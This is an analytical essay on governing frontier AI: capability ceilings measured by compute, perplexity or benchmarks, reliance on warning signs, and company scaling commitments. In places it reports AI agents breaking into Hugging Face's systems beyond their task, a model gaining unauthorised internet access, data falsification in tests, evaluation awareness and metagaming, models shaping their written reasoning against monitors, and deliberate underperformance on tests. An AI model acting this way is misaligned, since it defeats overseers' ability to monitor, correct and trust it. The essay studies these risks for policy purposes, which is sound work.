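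To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first limit, Altman and Brockman would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. A week earlier, Pachocki gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a suitable milestone. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

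Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that this kind of monitoring is getting harder. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he acknowledged that stronger models can reason more without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains. A model with that skill could pass a monitorability test that relied on reading its reasoning. Kaplan still thinks developers can catch specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, if they strengthen the monitoring models along with the monitored ones.

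OpenAI's proposal does not specify a numerical limit, an enforcer or a date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not explain where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Reuters had similarly criticized Pachocki's essay for not specifying the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Until somebody specifies these details, a company can endorse the limits without changing its plans.

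### What to measure

#### Compute

Of the main yardsticks for a ceiling, compute is the only one inspectors can check before a system exists. But it measures what goes into training, and developers keep getting more capability from the same amount. If that gain is threefold each year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, a fixed cap would soon permit much more capable systems.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing AI laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs produce more capable models, just as companies were turning to models that use more compute to reason while answering. Kaplan's figures support the warning. A training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have stopped only a minority of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, and many of them took far less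 compute than that to train.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens a fixed cap further. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies that learn from American models to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. One powerful model built before the cap took effect, or in a country that rejected it, could help many developers approach the same ability with much less compute. Aguirre's way of counting would include the stronger model's compute, but only if the developer admitted using that model. Inspectors would struggle to prove that a particular page of text came from an AI.

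#### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so better training methods show up in the score instead of escaping it. Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. Lower scores are better, so a ceiling on ability would be a minimum score. If the typical probability (the geometric mean) rises from 37% to 50%, the score falls from 0.99 to about 0.69. That small range covers most of the progress since the first ChatGPT, judging by the abilities The Free Press Journal lists from Pachocki's essay.

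| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Pachocki expects new abilities but does not know which |

A limit of 0.8 would have prevented the mathematics and the new hacking abilities. But in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky comments that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki adds that no model can reach zero, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. In Mint's *Explained*, he lists as one of the measure's weaknesses that smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum. If limits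 were evenly spaced, each step to the next would therefore be more dangerous than the last.

Kaplan sets out three further problems in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the most important being that the perplexity score covers only pre-training. It does not change when developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, write code or act as an agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a perplexity score of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a better perplexity score than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower ability score (137 against 149). A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

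His other two problems concern how companies would respond to a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan thinks developers could, at almost no cost, change their training so that the score looked worse without weakening the model. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit on perplexity alone could bring an alignment breakdown closer.

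Comparing scores across companies is difficult too, since they divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. OpenAI's test set comes from its own code. But Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same set and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies that cooperate can therefore share a test set. Microsoft suggests that companies using different tokens could compare scores per byte of text.

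The recent pace of progress leaves little time to agree on a ceiling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company at 0.76 would have needed almost three years to reach a limit of 0.70 at the old rate, but would need less than five months at the new one. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

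#### Benchmark scores

Tests of finished models capture what reinforcement learning adds. But test developers have trouble keeping up, and models tend to reach the top of a test within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The research group's Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines nearly 40 tests. Epoch AI explains that a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI together, so the index can compare two models that were never given the same test.

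The result resembles an IQ score and has similar limits. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the step from IQ 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. The amount of capability that a ceiling of 150 allows would therefore depend partly on the statisticians' choices. People also choose tests with current models in mind, so the index may miss a new kind of ability. A company could train its model to do badly on the tests to stay under the ceiling.

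Kaplan proposes combining perplexity with measures of finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitors, and how much they speed up AI research. If a company had to stop when any one measure crossed its limit, it would gain little by manipulating the perplexity score. However, a faulty measure could also stop a harmless model.

### Choosing a level when nobody knows where the danger starts

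Even if governments could measure AI capability perfectly, they would still have to decide where to put the ceiling. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100, and alignment breaks down at a single unknown point that is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. A cap at 20 leaves a 20% risk that the breakdown lies below it, and gives up all the benefits of AI between 20 and 100. A cap at 10 halves the risk but also gives up the benefits between 10 and 20.

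To compare caps, suppose that each point of capability brings one unit of benefit, and that a breakdown destroys the benefits and does *L* units of harm as well. The expected value of a cap at *c* is

*c* × (1 − *c*/100) − *L* × *c*/100

| Cap | Risk of breakdown | Value if *L* = 20 | Value if *L* = 60 | Value if *L* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7 | 3 | −21 |
| 20 | 20% | 12 | 4 | −44 |
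| 40 | 40% | 16 | 0 | −96 |
| 80 | 80% | 0 | −32 | −224 |

The best cap is (100 − *L*)/2, which is 40 for the mildest breakdown in the table and 20 for the middle one. Once the harm reaches 100, equal to the most benefit the scale allows, the best cap is zero. Someone who expects a breakdown to kill everyone, and has no idea at what level it would happen, should therefore want the ceiling as low as possible. In practice, that means halting AI at its present level.

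A higher ceiling makes sense only with some information about where the breakdown is, and safe experience provides a little. If AI has already reached 15 without a breakdown, a cap at 20 leaves a risk of 5 in 85, or about 6%. But this assumes that people would have noticed a breakdown. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's larger recent models score better than its smaller ones on automated tests for misalignment, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes these scores less encouraging.

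A theory of where the danger lies would help more. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the breakdown comes between 60 and 80, and the other 20% is spread evenly over the rest of the scale. A cap at 50 then leaves a risk of 12.5%, compared with 50% in the original example. Aguirre has such a theory: he expects the worst dangers in systems that combine human-level autonomy, generality and intelligence. If he has placed the danger point too high, the breakdown can happen below the ceiling.

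### Narrow systems under the ceiling

Aguirre would allow what he calls Tool AI, including systems far better than people at particular jobs. He expects them to transform medicine, speed up science and improve education, and thinks people could combine several of them while keeping control. Researchers could still use a specialised model to search for drugs or read medical scans. They would lose access to general systems that could run a whole research project, and perhaps to the kind that now produces original mathematics.

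*My Alignment “Plan”* suggests permitting only systems that automate processes people already trust, as a calculator automates long multiplication. It acknowledges that this criterion is vague. For example, someone could argue that neural networks are safe because they consist of matrix multiplication, which everybody trusts.

A narrow system can also do great harm without any alignment failure, because a person can use it for a harmful goal. A model that predicts how poisonous a molecule is helps a drug company discard dangerous candidates, but it would also help a poisoner find them. A program that finds security flaws is equally useful to engineers who repair software and criminals who attack it. An attacker could build such a program into a worm, which copies itself from computer to computer. The worm would have autonomy and great skill but almost no generality, so it would escape a ban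 on systems that combine all three. Aguirre's risk-based rules could cover it if regulators did not assume that specialised systems were safe.

Of all narrow systems, one that does AI research would most endanger the ceiling, because it could find methods that need less compute. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. A ceiling that allowed companies to automate AI research could become obsolete within a few years, even if every company obeyed it.

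## Relying on warning signs

A ceiling requires guessing where the danger starts. Governments could avoid guessing by letting development continue until something goes visibly wrong, then stopping it. Most of them do something close to this now. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, describes the current approach as letting companies race ahead and trusting them to brake if things get dangerous. Nobody has to give up AI's benefits until a warning sign appears. The approach suits researchers such as Leike, who expect gradual progress.

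The strategy works only if five things happen in order:

1. **A sign occurs.** A system misbehaves in a way that reveals the danger, while people can still stop it.
2. **Someone notices.** The misbehaviour does not stay hidden in a log that nobody reads.
3. **They read it correctly.** They see a symptom of a general problem and not an isolated bug.
4. **Enough people agree.** These must include the people with the power to stop development.
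5. **They act in time.** The restrictions take effect before anyone builds a system that nobody can correct.

If each link has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, all five hold 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 80% per link, the figure is 33%. These numbers are only illustrative. A dramatic event would strengthen several links at once, because more people would notice it and fewer would dispute it.

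### Whether a breakdown would send a sign

If alignment breaks down as abruptly as Soares expects, there may be no smaller failures beforehand to learn from. A system that understood its situation would also have a reason to behave well until misbehaviour could succeed.

A warning shot is a failure that alarms the public but falls short of catastrophe. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. They also argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survived would come from a much weaker system. People might then draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example,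 companies might say they had to build better AI faster to defend against the next one.

The opposing view is that weaker systems will fail first, and in public. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a warning now looks more likely than people once assumed. One reason is that AI abilities are uneven, so a system may be good enough at hacking to attack a company but too poor at planning to get away with it. Another is that progress may be slow or stall, leaving more time for imperfect systems to go wrong. Developers also run very many copies of a system, and a single copy that acts too early can expose the others.

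The events of 2026 partly support this view, since AI agents failed in public before any could cause a catastrophe. But early failures also show developers which behaviour to train away. If that training removes the visible failures but leaves their cause, later systems will give fewer warning signs even though they are more dangerous.

### Whether tests can reveal the danger

Developers can look for warning signs in tests instead of waiting for a public failure. This works only if a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

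In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that this recognition had grown while OpenAI was training its o3 model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, traces its origin by examining a stage of training that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

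They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Metagaming increased even in tests where the model's reasoning did not get longer. In a test that tempted the model to falsify a log, safety training reduced misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7% by the time OpenAI released the model, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader.

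In many of the tests, o3 misbehaved as often as before even while it reasoned about who might be watching. But a good result is weaker evidence when the model knows it is being tested.

The problem extends beyond one company. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, found that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that a research lab in Singapore saw Chinese models go from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

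### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. The evidence comes from OpenAI's tests and from two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports most of it, and the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds the result in the table's top row.

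| Test | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: very hard or impossible tasks with a tempting target outside the permitted scope | GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in 48% of cases, Astra in none | OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face break-in, so it resembles a failure the company already knew about |
| OpenAI: simulated replays of 54,218 coding tasks | 73 serious flags for Sol, 34 for Astra | Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, Sol's in 2.8% |
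| Apollo: simulated research task | Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, Astra in 17 of 10,000 | Across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness in 41% to 51% of samples |
| AISI: simulated hacking challenges | Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the rules ruled out internet access more explicitly | Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated |

Apollo had three days to test Astra. Given this short period and the high rate of awareness, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against alignment.

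Test awareness can hide nearly all of a model's misbehaviour only if the model recognises nearly every test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators will still see misbehaviour in 5% of them. If it recognises 99%, that figure falls to 0.1%. Recognising half of the tests could not by itself explain a fall from 36% to 0.17%, so Astra either behaves better than Sol in that task or recognises far more tests than it states in writing.

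OpenAI's other findings make the second explanation harder to rule out. Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol and often leaves out the evidence that a monitor would need. When OpenAI excluded the replayed tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is the best evidence of a real improvement, but the check cannot detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

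*GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong review of OpenAI's system card, argues that nobody can infer a model's alignment from its record on everyday tasks, and that OpenAI should claim only that the model did better on the tests. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the card stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting. The company also warns that if monitoring gets much worse in future models, it will soon have far less confidence that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that he was "deeply worried" and that monitoring has no good substitute at present, according to Transformer.

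### Seeing smoke without hearing an alarm

People can see a warning sign and still do nothing. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky published in October 2017, begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

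Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People respond to the alarm because everyone hears it and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AI will produce warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because someone will always be able to explain each sign away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, people concluded that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

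Experts may be no better at reading the signs. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky recalls asking a panel of AI researchers, who had agreed that human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who wait for an alarm will, at best, act when it is "too late to help much".

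The essay is about the arrival of human-level AI, but its argument also applies to the failure of alignment. Branwen made this connection after the trouble with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. He wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", a remark repeated by a commenter on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*. One person may call an incident a warning while another calls it a minor bug that is easy to fix.

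In the essay, Yudkowsky predicted that, until the end, people would fear embarrassment if they said such AI was close. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies say so regularly. He did allow that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end, so either he overestimated how long the embarrassment would last or the end is near. His prediction that people would go on disagreeing about what the signs mean has held up much better.

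### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while attempting difficult test tasks. Nobody had told them to. Transformer reports that more than a thousand agents found each other on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that hundreds joined the attack. Investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened, which would be harder with a model that writes out as little of its reasoning as Astra.

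Nobody had predicted the attack from tests. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, Apollo published an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, days before the break-in, and found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. That finding may well have been right, because Apollo was looking for deception and sabotage, while the agents' fault was ignoring the limits of their task.

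The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that OpenAI paused some of its training in September after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised internet access. The system card mentions that models from other developers had also acted outside their permitted limits after wrongly concluding that parts of their surroundings were simulated. This side effect of evaluation awareness is troubling because a model that mistakes the real world for a test may do real damage.

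### What followed, and what did not

Companies reacted fastest. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing, began monitoring all tool use by its most capable models, and paused some of its work. It also trained and tested Astra with the break-in in mind. In November Anthropic announced a delay to its next model, though it said no incident had prompted the delay. In 2022 a commenter on Soares's post *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* had predicted that a warning might persuade the leading labs to slow down even if governments did nothing, and that this might buy a couple of years. The companies did slow down, but their pauses and delays have lasted weeks, and OpenAI released Astra less than two months after the break-in.

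Public opinion favored caution. Rob Wiblin, another 80,000 Hours podcast host, reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slow development, and Republicans are almost as likely to agree as everyone else. These figures cover a single point in time, so they cannot show how much the incidents changed opinion.

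In the November elections, the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the vote against the government. He wants much stricter rules himself, but politicians can't infer a clear instruction from an issue ranked that low. He thinks the Hugging Face hacks and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did the most to build support for action within Congress.

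The federal government adopted no binding limits, and Trump opposes both binding limits and pacing. In late September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which would help people notice warning signs but does not oblige anyone to act on them. Laws in California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but Business Standard notes that they do not limit how quickly models can improve themselves.

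The new Congress may do more when it meets in January. An AI bill that every Democrat supported would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. To override a presidential veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many Republican votes. He suggests working around the veto by attaching measures to bills that the president cannot easily refuse, such as the annual defence bill, and by making company staff answer questions under oath. He would also start with measures that already have support in both parties, such as better protection against the theft of models.

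The break-in had not led to any binding federal rule by early December, almost five months later. A warning sign that came five months before an alignment breakdown would therefore have been too late to produce such a rule.

### Breakdown or carelessness

Whether the strategy failed in 2026 depends on what the incidents were signs of. If they were signs of ordinary carelessness, the modest reaction may have been about right.

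The evidence for carelessness is that the agents overstepped while doing tasks people had given them. OpenAI grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and reserves the top grade for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the system card, only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered it. In AISI's simulations, Astra often tried to ask for permission before acting, and a clearer rule cut attacks on outside targets from 12% of runs to 0.4%. On this reading, the remedies are clear instructions, secure test environments and better training, and OpenAI's fall from 48% to zero shows that they work.

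People who accept the hard-alignment hypothesis see the same results as a warning, a small example of the failure they expect. Astra got a perfect score of zero on OpenAI's test but attacked outside targets in 12% of AISI's runs, in a setting that also resembled the summer's incidents. One would expect this gap if training had removed a particular behaviour without giving the model a general respect for limits. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the break-in, compares the drop in Astra's score to "whack-a-mole".

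Astra often suspected that the targets in AISI's experiment were simulated, and it sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the result is weak evidence of what it would do in the real world. AISI is running further experiments to find out.

The breakdown reading is more convincing about how developers repair faults than about how close a catastrophe is. People noticed the July attack, stopped it and reconstructed it, which they could not do with the kind of system Soares fears. But nobody has shown that the repairs work outside the situations that prompted them. Developers could test this by putting each new model in situations that its training did not cover and that it is unlikely to recognise as tests. If misbehaviour kept returning in new forms as models improved, the carelessness reading would become hard to defend.

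### Preparing for a larger shock

Wiblin thinks it will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face hacks to change Trump's mind or win enough votes to override him. His examples range from mild ones, such as a similar incident in which agents seek power over a long period or interrupt services that ordinary people use, to severe ones, such as attacks that disable critical infrastructure, a rogue AI that nobody can fully shut down, or a pandemic caused by AI.

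Even a larger shock might not produce the right response. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which grades possible events by whether society would act on them, notes that COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have not bought the protection that could prevent another pandemic, such as equipment stockpiles and better ventilation. Yudkowsky and Soares write that in 2025 researchers could still make viruses more dangerous in laboratories, largely without restriction, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the origin of COVID-19.

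Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a shock that did lead to drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The example suggests that a crisis favours whatever plan already has supporters in government. They conclude that people who want a ban on superintelligence should prepare now instead of hoping for a disaster.

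Wiblin gives similar advice, though he also wants rules before the next incident. He argues that if willingness to act could soon be ten or a hundred times greater, people should draft good laws while they have time to think. He expects the legislators who respond later to know less about AI than today's specialists, and the public to be much angrier, so interfering with AI companies might become popular for its own sake. He thinks campaigners will rally around a demand to ban superintelligence. That demand is easy to explain, but somebody still has to write a workable definition of superintelligence, as the wording of the Sanders bill shows.

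One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that society might create an alarm by choosing some advance in AI, even a fairly arbitrary one, and training people to react to it. People leave a building when a fire alarm sounds partly because they have practised since childhood in school drills. Governments and companies that had chosen the event beforehand would not have to argue afterwards about what it meant. The alarm would help only if the event came before the breakdown and people kept to their agreement when stopping had become expensive.

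## Promises to stop when a threshold is reached

A company can promise in advance to add safeguards or stop if one of its models reaches a specified dangerous level of ability. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Much of the promise's appeal is that it requires little of the company until a model reaches the threshold. It guards against an alignment breakdown only if the threshold comes before the breakdown, and if the company recognises that a model has reached it and keeps its word.

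### How a conditional commitment works

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons is a good example, because the company has already applied it.

1. **Threshold.** The company names an ability that would make its models much more dangerous. Here it is the ability to give significant help with such a weapon to someone with a basic scientific education.
2. **Test.** The company checks whether a model has the ability, through quick tests of its knowledge and slower laboratory trials.
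3. **Safeguard.** If the model has the ability, the company must have stronger protection in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better security against theft.
4. **Stop.** If the safeguard is not ready, the company holds the model back and, under a strict policy, does not train a more capable one.

Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025. In a post about the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that this part had worked and that the need to comply had pushed its staff to build better filters at a reasonable cost.

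The tests worked less well. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick ones, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and added the safeguards as a precaution. A company with the same doubts would be much slower to stop training, because stopping costs far more than adding a filter.

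Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended these policies as rough first versions, like software that a company releases early and then improves. He argued that mature research on AI risk could take decades, and that AI will keep advancing in the meantime. He suggested that critics should judge a policy less by its rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether the company settles the open questions.

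### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has often revised its policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of the changes. The following changes matter most for a promise to stop.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First version, with a pledge to pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; a general argument that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance |
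| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next level before it builds models at the current one |
| May 2025 | Security rules for current models no longer have to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the pledge to pause |
| April and July 2026 | Anthropic rewords the AI research threshold twice |

Some of these changes corrected real mistakes. The first policy, for example, treated some early signs of autonomy as a reason for stronger safeguards, but Anthropic later decided that those signs were not dangerous enough to need them. Revision also allowed the company to remove its promise to pause. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

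Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, the US government had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards planned for later levels were probably beyond any single company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

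These reasons rest on the argument that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. Even so, the main reason to make a promise in advance is to bind the company when it is most tempted to continue, and competition is its strongest temptation.

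Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor with a model past that threshold can make such an argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own protection was at least as good. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

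Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore rarely be sure that no rival was close. The second situation requires every leading competitor to have a convincing safety argument for a very capable model, and nobody has shown how to write one.

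### When a rival does not stop

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception for competition to its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

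These conditions would prevent a company from copying its most careless competitor, but they would still let it weaken its safeguards. If safeguards were scored out of ten, and OpenAI scored 8 while a rival released a dangerous model with a score of 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be the more careful of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was one of critics' main objections to the new framework.

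According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from the same period, hacking skill was the only category in the framework that triggered safeguards against a misaligned model, so a model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking would not have triggered them. The review also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at Critical, the highest level on its scale.

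### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Anthropic's AI research threshold is the one most closely tied to capabilities outrunning alignment, because crossing it would mean that AI was dramatically speeding up its own development. The threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

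On 10 November 2026, days before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the company's other statements. Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that any current model had crossed the threshold. A day earlier, in a published document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that the model probably had not.

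Outsiders had suspected a crossing before then. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR later leaned towards thinking they had, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

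If experts with access to the company's private data cannot agree whether a threshold has been reached, a promise to stop at that threshold is hard to enforce. Letting the company act on its forecasts helps, because results from finished models arrive months after the research that produced them. But it also means the public cannot see the evidence. Anthropic redacted forecasts from METR's assessment, and it has not said which future models it had in mind.

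Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, it will pursue ambitious security research, log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models' alignment more systematically, and publish risk reports for outside review. Anthropic recommends that any developer in the industry that reaches this threshold make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals in training, and treat the evidence as suspect because AI systems might have manipulated it. Anthropic has not promised to meet that standard itself before continuing.

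### What clean tests can show

A company uses a threshold to judge when a model has become able to do serious harm. Whether the model would do that harm depends on its alignment. Under the hard-alignment hypothesis, a model's aims could change while its behaviour in tests stays the same, and this becomes easier as the model gets better at recognising tests.

How much a company learns from clean alignment tests depends on what they could have caught. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model's alignment has broken down. If an aligned model always passes, the chance of a breakdown after a set of clean tests is

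*p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance before the tests and *m* is the chance that a model whose alignment had broken down would pass them all.

If five independent tests each catch half of breakdowns, *m* is (½)⁵, or about 3%. The risk falls from 20% to about 0.8%, and a careful company might reasonably continue.

If half of all breakdowns are invisible to every test, perhaps because the model can detect when it is being watched, and each test catches half of the rest, then *m* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03, or about 52%. The risk after the same five clean results is then about 11%, and more tests of the same kind would barely lower it.

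| Share of breakdowns no test can reveal | Risk after five clean tests | Risk after any number of clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | Approaches zero |
| 10% | 3.1% | At least 2.4% |
| 25% | 6.4% | At least 5.9% |
| 50% | 11.4% | At least 11.1% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

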